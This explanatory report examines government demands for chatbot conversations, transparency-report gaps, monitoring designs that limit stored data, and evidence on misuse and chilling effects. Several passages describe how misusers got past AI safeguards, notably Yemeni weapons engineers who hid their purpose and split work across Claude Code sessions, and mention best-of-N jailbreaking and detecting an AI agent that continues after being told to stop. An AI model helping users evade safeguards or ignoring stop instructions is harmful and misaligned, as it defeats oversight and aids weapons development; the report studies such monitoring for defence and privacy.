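Anthropic has received far fewer demands. In the second half of 2024, it received one request, for one user's account details, and provided nothing. It reported no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received two content requests and answered both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts, and provided data in seven cases.

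Anthropic provided data for seven out of 20 demands, a much lower share than OpenAI's 146 out of 224. Anthropic doesn't necessarily resist more, because it prefers to send investigators to its business customers, and a demand it redirected might be counted as one for which it provided no data.

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic updated its transparency page with data on bans and child-safety reports for January to June, but not on government requests. Its latest report on government requests covered 2025, so it was too early to tell whether Anthropic had seen the same jump in requests as OpenAI.

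### What "0–99" means

Companies can't publish the exact number of national-security demands they receive. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets them report in one of several sets of ranges, but the narrower ranges require them to combine different kinds of demand. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024, the narrowest range the law allows. Companies can use this range only once a year and after a year's delay, so Anthropic can't publish its 2026 figure in this range before the end of 2027.

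These ranges cover both National Security Letters and FISA orders. A company that received one letter asking for a name would publish the same "0–99" as a company that received 90 orders for full conversations. Twitter fought for years to publish exact numbers, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in 2023.

A company that has received no demands that it must keep secret is free to say so. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, lists "None" for each half-year from the start of 2021 to June 2025. But a company that expects a demand one day may report a range from the start, because a switch from "none" to "0–99" would reveal the first one. The ranges that OpenAI and Anthropic report therefore don't show that either has received a demand.

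### Chatbots inside larger companies

As of 2025, Google, Microsoft and Meta published counts of government requests that did not list Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI separately. Google's total could include thousands of demands for Gemini chats or none. xAI does not appear to have published any count for Grok, so the FBI's warrant for a suspect's Grok prompts became public only through the court case.

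These companies may find it hard to count demands for chatbot data separately, because one warrant can cover a suspect's email, photographs and AI conversations. But they could count a demand once for each service named in it, although these counts would add up to more than the total number of demands.

### What the counts leave out

OpenAI's referrals to the police probably matter most. The company made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That exceeds the 146 content requests it received in the previous six months. The referrals don't belong in the table above because no government asked for them.

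OpenAI said that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but did not say which countries received them or how many led to arrests. As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected the boy, but the count of 200 can't show how much of each conversation the police received, or how many of the people reported were harmless.

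On 30 October, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it did not commit to breaking down referrals by country. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI closes their teenager's account over violence.

The public totals don't distinguish reverse prompt searches from other requests. The Maine warrant would count as one request, just like a warrant for a named person's account, even if OpenAI had to search millions of conversations to answer it. The number of accounts disclosed is a partial check on how many people a search exposed. OpenAI disclosed the contents of 84 accounts for 62 requests in the second half of 2025, so no search in that group can have exposed hundreds of people. But the figure doesn't show how many users' prompts the company searched.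 It is also a poor measure of how much the police read, since an account may hold one question or three years of daily conversation.

Public counts also omit chats found on seized devices. When FBI agents found Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude in his home, Anthropic had no demand to count. Nor does Anthropic have one to count when investigators go directly to an employer for its staff's conversations. Anthropic generally asks them to do this for business customers, which is fair to the customer because it can then object, but the employer probably publishes no transparency report.

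According to OpenAI (2026), the company handles demands from private litigants separately. Its government totals exclude these demands, so the table does not include the 20 million conversations in the New York Times litigation.

Foreign demands are also hard to find because OpenAI doesn't divide its totals by country. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* records no orders from EU governments in 2025, but it counts only orders made under the Act. French police could have obtained a user's chats through a treaty request, for example, and the letter would not count it.

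### What a useful report would contain

Other companies already publish some of the missing detail. Apple counts requests about devices, accounts and preservation separately, and sorts American ones by type of legal process. Automattic lists requests from EU countries one by one and gives its median response time. In an earlier report, Automattic also described some requests that it had turned down. An AI company would need to add lines for its own kinds of record. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

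| Line in the report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Warrants from US authorities | 140 received: 110 answered in full, 15 narrowed, 10 with no matching account, 5 refused |
| Reverse prompt searches | 3 received, 1 refused; 60 million conversations searched, 2 accounts disclosed |
| Amount of text | Typical account: 45 conversations over two months; largest: 6,200 over three years |
| Monitoring records | Flags or risk scores disclosed for 22 accounts, reviewers' notes for 6 |
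| Secrecy | 90 non-disclosure orders, 2 challenged; 60 users told afterwards, 30 still uninformed |
| Referrals | 210 sent, 180 of them in the United States; 40 known arrests, 25 people known to be harmless |
| Business customers | 35 demands redirected |

A count of demands that came with non-disclosure orders would be the easiest line to add and perhaps the most valuable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the number of users it has notified, so outsiders can't check how often the promise of notice leads to actual notice. If courts attach non-disclosure orders to nine in ten warrants, for example, the promise has little practical effect.

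Police could reasonably object that suspects can learn of an investigation from small counts. If a company reported one warrant from Iceland, an Icelandic fraudster might guess whose account it was. Companies could combine the counts for countries with few demands, or publish the detailed counts a year late.

Even a perfect company report would not count the seized phones. Abdalla notes that the Global Network Initiative is preparing a study of how governments and others obtain AI data through legal processes, which may help. A permanent count would have to come from the courts or the police. Federal law already requires judges and prosecutors to report each wiretap order, and the federal courts to publish an annual account of the suspected crimes, the number of people overheard and the convictions that followed. As of 2025, Congress had not required the same for warrants that seek stored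 conversations.

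## Monitoring systems that leave less for a government to take

Transparency reports count what companies hand over to governments, but how much data a company has available to hand over depends largely on how its engineers built the monitoring system. Five questions help compare designs: what data exists, who holds it, who holds the decryption key, who can receive a government order for it, and what misuse the company will miss.

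### Checking each request and discarding it

Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers check a prompt and its response as they pass through, and the company then deletes the text. A government that later serves a warrant can get account details but no conversations.

Zero data retention (ZDR) can still leave a little data behind. According to OpenAI's developer documentation as of late November 2026, ZDR removes customer content from the monitoring logs. The documentation describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so a risk score may be kept after the prompt that produced it is gone. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its chips for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. This remaining data would be of little use to an investigator who seeks it a month later.

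The main drawback is that the company can't detect an attack spread over many requests. It could recover some of this ability without keeping text. Counting refused requests would expose best-of-N jailbreaking, but not an operation split into ordinary-looking tasks that the model never refuses.

### Short windows with logged access

A company can instead keep everything for a short time, as Anthropic does for 30 days with its most capable models. In the earlier worked example, a three-day retention period would cut the stored text from 300 million conversations to 30 million. A shorter period also gives police less time to send a preservation request.

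The company still holds the text and usually the key, so a government would serve its warrant on the company. Anthropic lets eligible organisations add their own encryption keys and see records of who has accessed their data. An access log that staff can't alter provides a modest check on government overreach, because an auditor could compare the accesses it records with the number of disclosures the company reported.

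### Grouped summaries

Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it described in a 2024 paper, to learn how people use Claude in general without its staff reading anyone's chats. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, such as "revising for chemistry exams". Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* adds that a group must reach a minimum size and that an automated check looks for anything that could identify individuals or small groups of customers.

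To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers ran it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so Clio may be slightly less accurate on them. Anthropic also says it has tested and audited the outputs and found no identifiable private information in them.

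Clio can find some misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts producing search-engine spam from similar prompts, and removed the accounts. To do this, staff must have had a way to trace a group back to its accounts, which gives up some of the privacy. Clio is also a poor tool for finding a lone poisoner, because a group appears only if it includes enough accounts. If the minimum were 500, for example, a group of three people planning murders would not appear.

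In 2025, Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Clio relies on a model to leave out private details. The same year, Google researchers proposed Urania, which instead provides a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise so that including or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, plus a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. A prosecutor who read the results could learn very little about whether a particular chat was among the sources. But the noise also hides rare topics, including serious misuse.

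Neither system deletes the conversations it summarises. If a company runs Clio on chats that it also stores, a government can still obtain the chats with a warrant. Grouped summaries leave less for a government to take only if the company deletes the originals.

### Processing in sealed hardware

A company can also run its model on machines that its own staff can't look into. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. A chatbot could use one like this:

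1. The user's app asks the server to prove which software it is running.
2. The chip replies with a signed digital fingerprint of that software. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The app compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions and stops if it doesn't match.
4. The app encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed environment can read it.
5. The model and the classifiers run inside. The encrypted answer goes back to the user, and the software erases the text. At most, a label such as "violence, high risk" goes to the company.

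Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works broadly this way. Meta and Google announced similar systems in 2025 for some of their AI features. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* said that better hardware could make it possible to encrypt prompts for the particular chips that process them.

If the design works, a company that receives a warrant has nothing readable to hand over. But in October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected environments on recent Intel and AMD server chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator has.

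The monitoring itself creates other difficulties. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that sealed hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. If a wrongly banned user appeals, for example, nobody at the company can read the conversation unless the user supplies it. Software updates matter most for surveillance because whoever controls the next version decides what leaves the sealed environment.

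### Storage on the user's device

Google told the U.S. Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History data after moving that data to users' devices in July 2025. Google achieved this without winning a case, because a geofence warrant depends on a central database and it no longer had one. The more than 500 million people who had turned the feature on could still see their own timelines, and Google offered them a server backup that it said it couldn't read.

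Since the change, police must suspect somebody before they can look at that person's timeline. People's movements still aren't secret, because police with a warrant can search a suspect's phone and phone companies have cell-tower records.

A chatbot company could store chat histories in the same way. It would still have to receive each prompt to answer it, but the only permanent copy would be on the user's phone. The app could resend older messages when needed. A reverse prompt search would then find only what the company had kept from the last few days. The company would also be limited to those records when it investigated misuse.

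If the model runs on the phone, no prompt needs to leave it, and the company can't monitor anything unless the phone sends it reports about the owner. Apple proposed a similar system in 2021, which would have checked photos on iPhones for known child abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud. The plan met strong opposition from critics, who warned that governments would demand checks for other material, and Apple dropped it in 2022. Models small enough for a phone are much weaker than the best ones, which makes them less useful to everyone, including attackers.

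### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse across many requests while keeping the company's promise of zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions. In one, prompts and responses stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys the customer controls. In both, automated systems search related interactions for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that continues after being told to stop.

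When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and investigates it using its own records. The customer can choose to send OpenAI some of the content to appeal or to help with an investigation. It may feel pressure to do so, because OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone, and a customer that has lost access through a false alarm may have to share its conversations to get it back.

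OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation cited the white paper and a setup guide, and gave terms for both versions. These terms make the version stored at OpenAI look weaker than the preview did. In this version, called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law". The terms don't mention keys held by the customer. A warrant is a legal requirement, so a government could probably obtain these conversations with an order to OpenAI.

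Customers may not get to choose between the versions. OpenAI can give a customer written notice that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR for them, and the customer's content then goes into Private Retention. It can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged conversations, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A company may be able to use an encryption key that its customer holds. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* explains the company's existing system for customer-managed keys. OpenAI encrypts the data with keys it generates, then encrypts those keys with the customer's key. The customer has to give OpenAI permission to decrypt, since the service couldn't otherwise use the data. The customer can presumably withdraw this permission, but until then OpenAI's systems can decrypt the data. If Private Safety Processing works similarly,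 a court may ask why OpenAI can't use the same permission to answer a warrant.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that prompts and responses can go into the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone has stolen the customer's login credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

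Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or unpublished financial information, and they wanted their own people to do the reviewing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

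Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. If a bank chose only the first two, Anthropic's reviewers might still read its flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage.

Anthropic's announcement is less specific than OpenAI's about what the AI company learns. OpenAI receives a category and a severity, while Anthropic says only that flags go to the customer. Anthropic would need to receive some signal itself to deal with a customer that ignored the flags or was the attacker.

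The two companies' promises are mostly about what their employees can see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the companies' systems can still see the text, because the monitoring software has to decrypt it to scan it. When the plans became public, neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit.

Anthropic promised to make the system broadly available in the autumn of 2026. In late November, Anthropic still stated on its help page that the system "will roll out in phases". Filling in the *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request form does not guarantee access.

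### Personal accounts and suspected child abuse images

Neither system covers the accounts people are most likely to use to discuss a divorce or an illness. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans and that the new system does not change their data settings.

These systems would be hard to extend to personal accounts in their current form. A bank has a security team that can investigate an employee, but on a personal account the customer is usually also the suspect, so the company would be asking him to investigate himself.

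OpenAI also makes an exception to zero data retention (ZDR) for child abuse images. It scans the images and files that business customers upload, and if a classifier detects possible abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review. If the classifier is wrong, a reviewer could see an innocent private photograph, such as one a parent took of a sick child.

### Orders that still work

If a bank holds its own logs, investigators can seek them from the bank, which may be easier than going to the AI company. Police generally need a warrant to get conversations from a provider, but they can often get a company's business records with a grand jury subpoena. The bank can object, but its interests may differ from those of the employee who typed the prompts.

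*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also raises the question of whether someone who sues the AI company could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. Neither company had addressed this. The answer may depend on whether the AI company has "control" of the logs. Having software that can read them at any time looks a little like control, but a contract that allows access only for safety checks would help the company argue otherwise.

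A government can also demand the signals, which may have less legal protection than conversations. An agency could ask OpenAI which customers had set off severe alerts for biological weapons in May, learn the name of a drug company with an ordinary vaccine programme, and subpoena it.

A legal hold can extend a short retention period. A business that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, and large banks are nearly always involved in a lawsuit. A court may also order a company to keep data that it normally discards. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal magistrate judge in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to preserve visitor data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A judge could apply the same reasoning to prompts under zero data retention (ZDR), though Magistrate Judge Ona Wang exempted ZDR customers from her 2025 preservation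 order against OpenAI.

Investigators may also ask for conversations that haven't happened yet. A wiretap order, which is harder to get than an ordinary warrant, can require a provider to help copy communications as they arrive. If prompts count as communications, deleting them a second later doesn't protect them from such an order.

### Can a court order a company to change its software?

If a company has nothing readable, the government can try to make it change the system. The FBI tried this with Apple in 2016. Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December. Apple gave the FBI the backups of Farook's iPhone that were on its servers, but the latest was made about six weeks before the attack. Newer data was on the locked phone, which might erase itself after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to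 supply software that would disable the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically.

The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that support their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used the act to make a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavily the order burdened it and whether investigators needed its help.

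The government argued that only Apple could sign software the phone would accept. Apple answered that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks and would create a dangerous tool. It also argued that Congress had never given the government this power, and that forcing the company to write code was compelled speech.

No appeals court ruled on the dispute between Apple and the FBI. The FBI dropped its request on 28 March, after an outside party helped it unlock the phone. A month earlier, in a Brooklyn drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had refused to order Apple to unlock another iPhone. He reasoned that the All Writs Act could not give courts a power that Congress had chosen not to grant.

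A chatbot company that uses ordinary servers would have a weaker case than Apple had for refusing a government order, because the company updates its software constantly and copying one user's prompts might take a few extra lines of code. An order to open a sealed system would look more like the one against Apple, since the company would have to build and sign a version that lets text out.

Public lists of approved software offer some protection. If users' apps refuse any version that isn't on the list, a company ordered to alter its software would have to publish the altered version where outside researchers could find it, even if a non-disclosure order silenced its staff. This wouldn't defeat a court order, but it would make a secret one much harder to carry out. A Section 702 directive or a British technical capability notice could separately require the company to help.

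### The designs compared

| Design | What exists | Who holds it | Who holds the key | Who can be served | Misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and discard | Account details, possibly scores | Provider | Provider | Provider, for what remains or for future prompts | Attacks spread over several requests |
| 30-day window | A month of text, and flagged text for longer | Provider | Provider, unless the customer adds its own | Provider | Attacks slower than a month |
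| Grouped summaries | Summaries, and the original chats unless erased | Provider | Provider | Provider | Lone offenders and small groups |
| Sealed hardware | Whatever the software stores inside | Provider's machines | The chip | Provider, mainly to change the software | Cases that need human judgement |
| History on the device | Full history | User | User | User; provider for any recent copies | Patterns older than those copies |
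| OpenAI, customer storage | Text, plus alert category and severity | Customer has the text, OpenAI the signals | Customer, though OpenAI's software can read the text | Customer for text, OpenAI for signals | Cases the customer misjudges |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted text and signals | OpenAI | Customer in the preview; not stated in the later terms | OpenAI, probably for both | Cases with no human reviewer |
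| Anthropic, all options chosen | A rolling window of text, plus flags | Customer | Customer, though Anthropic's software can read the text | Customer; Anthropic for any signals it keeps | Cases the customer misjudges or hides |

### A design for a consumer chatbot

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day on personal accounts. It could combine several of these designs to leave as little as possible for a government to take while still trying to catch murderers.

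1. Chat histories stay on users' devices. The provider stores only a backup that it can't decrypt.
2. The model and classifiers run in sealed hardware. A sealed store also keeps the last seven days of text so that the classifiers can compare requests. The hardware destroys each day's key after a week.
3. The classifiers flag 10,000 conversations a day. The provider receives the account, category, severity and date, and deletes these after 90 days unless a reviewer confirms the danger.
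4. The hardware releases only the 1,000 most serious cases a day to human reviewers, and only the relevant messages. The daily limit is part of the published software, so nobody can raise it secretly.
5. Reviewers clear 900 of the 1,000 cases. The provider deletes those messages after 30 days, which leaves time for appeals, and keeps the other 100 cases for two years.
6. Suspected child abuse images follow a separate route to reviewers, because the provider must report what it finds.

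Under the new design, the provider can read messages from about 100,000 conversations at any moment: 27,000 that reviewers have cleared (900 a day for 30 days) and 73,000 that they have confirmed (100 a day for 730 days). With the retention windows in the earlier example, it could read about 307 million, roughly 3,000 times as many. The new design also keeps about 900,000 recent flags, and another 70 million conversations in the sealed store. A court could reach those 70 million only by forcing a software change or breaking the hardware.

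This design has drawbacks. The provider would miss an attack that unfolded over a month, and users who lost their devices and backup keys would lose their histories. On a day with 1,500 serious cases, 500 would wait. Police would also lose useful evidence against people whose chats never raised an alarm.

If the user who asked how long a poison stays detectable is a novelist, the classifiers may give her question a moderate score. Nobody reads it, and the sealed copy is gone in a week and the flag in three months. If another user asks the same question and adds that he has bought the poison and will be serving dinner to a relative on Friday, the hardware releases those messages, and a reviewer can send them to the police that day. A detective who returns with a warrant three weeks later can get his account details and the same few messages, but will need his phone to read the rest.

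## What monitoring prevents and what it costs in privacy

A chatbot company that deletes most conversations within a week loses some evidence of misuse but exposes far fewer people to government surveillance. People disagree about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, partly because they care about different harms and partly because evidence about both the benefits and the drawbacks is limited.

### Four positions

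Safety teams argue that a single prompt often doesn't show what its author is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A patient attacker can make only requests like these for months, so on this view, deleting conversation history early mostly helps the attackers who plan furthest ahead.

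Supporters of police access see a chat log as ordinary evidence, like a bank statement or a text message. They argue that detectives have to persuade a judge before reading it, and that a crime shouldn't become harder to solve because the suspect confided in a chatbot instead of a friend. Police might not have solved the Denver arson, for example, without Google's search records. Some people outside law enforcement partly agree. Abdalla calls the demand for a ChatGPT user's identity in the Maine case appropriately scoped and says it helped solve the case, although agents seem to have identified the man by other means.

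Civil-liberties groups base their case on how much the archive reveals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites the examples of a user asking "how to get abortion pills" or "how to protect myself at a protest". It wants police to get a warrant for any chat log. It also wants companies to store less data that police could obtain, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying, and publish the number of bulk orders they receive. EFF accepts valid, specific warrants, so its dispute with police is mainly over reverse searches and the amount of data available to search.

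Others want companies to tell the police more. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, British Columbia's premier called for a national reporting threshold, and several people suing OpenAI argue that it knew of a danger and warned nobody. This position conflicts less with EFF's than it seems to, because although a company has to examine conversations to find threats, it can report a threat the day someone types it without keeping a long archive.

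### What the threat reports describe

The best published case for keeping conversation history concerns a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described how they used Claude Code, its programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket steered by a phone-class flight computer. They were also developing a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km. They ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to check the code.

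Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the engineers' requests, but not all. The engineers hid what the software was for and divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed their purpose. They test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours they asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

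A classifier that judged each message alone could easily have missed this, because code that steadies a rocket may look much like code that steadies a hobby drone. This supports keeping some history, but Anthropic doesn't say how far apart the sessions were, so we can't tell whether a week's worth would have been enough.

Another case in the same report is weaker evidence for long retention than it first appears. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, and Anthropic notes that the requests seemed "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls, and any one of those briefings might have revealed the scheme on its own.

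Statistics are less common than anecdotes. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, then scored each account from 0 to 100 on the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

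The researchers included only accounts they knew enough about to classify, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. A case that looks worrying can score high even if the attack would have failed. The study is good evidence that monitoring finds serious attackers, but it doesn't estimate how many go undetected.

The table adds cases from Anthropic's September report and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

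| Operation | Banned by | What the users did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Anthropic | Built malware and ran phishing against more than 20 organisations | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data; one theft included over 300,000 national identity records |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic | Attacked political parties, media and think tanks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
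| French advertising agency | Anthropic | Published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement from real readers |
| Russian-backed radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Wrote scripts and forged government documents | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Cambodian dating scam | OpenAI | Posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men | Probably hundreds of victims a month, by OpenAI's estimate |
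| Chinese campaign against US data centres | OpenAI | Wrote comments posing as Americans | Little or no engagement |

### How much harm did the bans prevent?

The espionage and hacktivist operations did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. The bans may well have spared later victims, but nobody can count how many. The fake news sites and the data-centre campaign had done little damage when the companies intervened, either because the companies acted early or because the campaigns weren't very good.

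Outsiders can check parts of these accounts, so a social media user quoted in The National (2026) was only partly right to complain that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified". The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner had already reported on the radio station, and Microsoft published its own report on a hotel Wi-Fi attack that Anthropic attributes to the Russian spies. OpenAI's investigators found posts on X and Telegram that matched text its models had written.

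It is much harder to check whether a ban prevented anything. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation is live, and then relies on public reporting and data from other companies. OpenAI learned what the dating scammers were earning mainly from the scammers' own messages, and could not confirm the figures. Both companies also choose which cases to publish, and have an interest in choosing ones that make their monitoring look useful. A more convincing report would follow banned groups for six months and show how many carried on elsewhere.

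### Do people stop asking?

EFF warns that without privacy protections people "would be chilled" in their use of AI, but it gives no data. The best-known measurements of this effect come from 2013. That June, newspapers began publishing documents from intelligence contractor Edward Snowden that revealed mass NSA surveillance.

Penney's *Chilling Effects* tested whether people read less on Wikipedia about subjects that might look suspicious after the June 2013 disclosures. He tracked views of terrorism-related articles over 32 months, spanning the periods before and after. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, average monthly views fell by 526,614, or about 19.5%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) gives a drop of nearly 30%, and a larger one for the topics that survey respondents had rated most sensitive. The figures probably differ because the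 lower one is the difference between the averages before and after June 2013, while the higher one seems to be an estimate of the sudden break in the trend.

That sudden break is the strongest part of the study. As Penney acknowledged, a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic could explain lower averages, but it wouldn't normally produce an abrupt fall in one month. The larger drop for more sensitive topics also fits the theory that readers were afraid.

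However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent unusual numbers of people to articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the later drop could be a return to normal. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, carefully states that the disclosures "coincided with" the drop.

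An MIT study of Google searches, described by Motherboard, found that people became less likely to search for terms that might make the government suspicious of them. The average drop was smaller than the one Penney found, according to Techdirt. Since both sets of data show a drop, some real effect seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Motherboard also quotes Penney's suggestion that the drop in reading might be permanent, though 32 months of data is weak evidence for that. The Standard reported that chilling effects are notoriously hard to document and so have had little influence on laws and court rulings.

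#### What chatbot users report

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 60- to 90-minute interviews with 18 Americans aged 22 to 45 who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth, and half lived in states that ban abortion.

Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health, but six of the nine in states with abortion bans said legal risk put them off asking one about abortion. Four of the nine in states where abortion is legal also said they wouldn't ask, because they either feared legal consequences or preferred more reliable sources. Half of all participants worried that the government could access or monitor such conversations.

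Fifteen participants said they already left personal details out of what they typed. One wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't, because "I didn't want to share that". She may have been afraid of the police, wary of the company or embarrassed. Another held back details about her age and menstrual cycle, and accepted that she would get only general answers. But a woman in a state that bans abortion gave a chatbot her location to find an abortion clinic for a friend.

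The researchers chose participants with both high and low levels of privacy concern, so "six of nine" isn't an estimate for American women. Many answers also described what a participant would do, not what she had done. But the study left out people who don't use chatbots for these questions, who may include the most frightened.

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI partner. Some worried that their conversations would be exposed or that the platform was watching, and tried to stay anonymous, but people tended to share more as they felt closer to the AI. The survey by Tran, Lu and colleagues found a similar gap between what people considered sensitive and what they typed.

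There is good evidence that people worry and weaker evidence that they change their behaviour. None of these chatbot studies compared what people typed before and after they learned about monitoring. The companies could make this comparison themselves. OpenAI, for example, could check whether the share of questions about abortion fell in June 2025, when users learned that it was keeping their deleted chats. It could publish the result as a single percentage without exposing anyone's conversation.

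### Does the provider have to hold the text?

The Yemen case makes it hard to argue that checking each message and then discarding it would be enough, but that doesn't mean the provider must hold the history. The systems announced in 2026 let business customers keep the logs while the provider's software searches them.

Stolen accounts are a good argument for letting customers hold their own logs and receive the alerts. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to reach a model, and mixed his traffic with the real owners'. A company that reviews its own logs and alerts may recognise that none of its staff typed his prompts. But customer-held logs would not have helped against the Yemeni engineers, because they would have received the alerts themselves.

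Some investigations also start with tips from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that began with a lead from WhatsApp, and a tip from All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio operation. Tips reduce the need to scan everyone, but a company still needs some record to find the account a tip describes.

The evidence therefore favours keeping some conversation history and letting trustworthy customers store theirs themselves. Providers seem justified in keeping the history of personal accounts and unknown customers for a short period. None of these cases shows a need to keep readable text for years.

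### Will access stay targeted?

The published record so far suggests that government requests for chatbot data have mostly been limited to a few accounts. The Maine warrant sought one account, and OpenAI's content disclosures in late 2025 averaged fewer than two accounts per request, though demands are growing quickly. Abdalla warns that police could misuse the Maine technique if there are no safeguards.

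The copyright litigation is less reassuring, because a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The case was civil and the chats did not include names, but the order shows that a judge may approve a bulk demand when the archive exists and the evidence seems relevant.

Courts have also become more sceptical of broad police searches, and *Chatrie* gives users a stronger argument than they had before June 2026. But the present restraint is weak evidence of what would happen if companies made it quick and easy to search by topic. The rapid growth of geofence warrants suggests investigators might use such a search heavily.

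### Do determined attackers move to their own machines?

A company can't monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. If attackers switch to one, monitoring exposes ordinary users but misses the most dangerous people.

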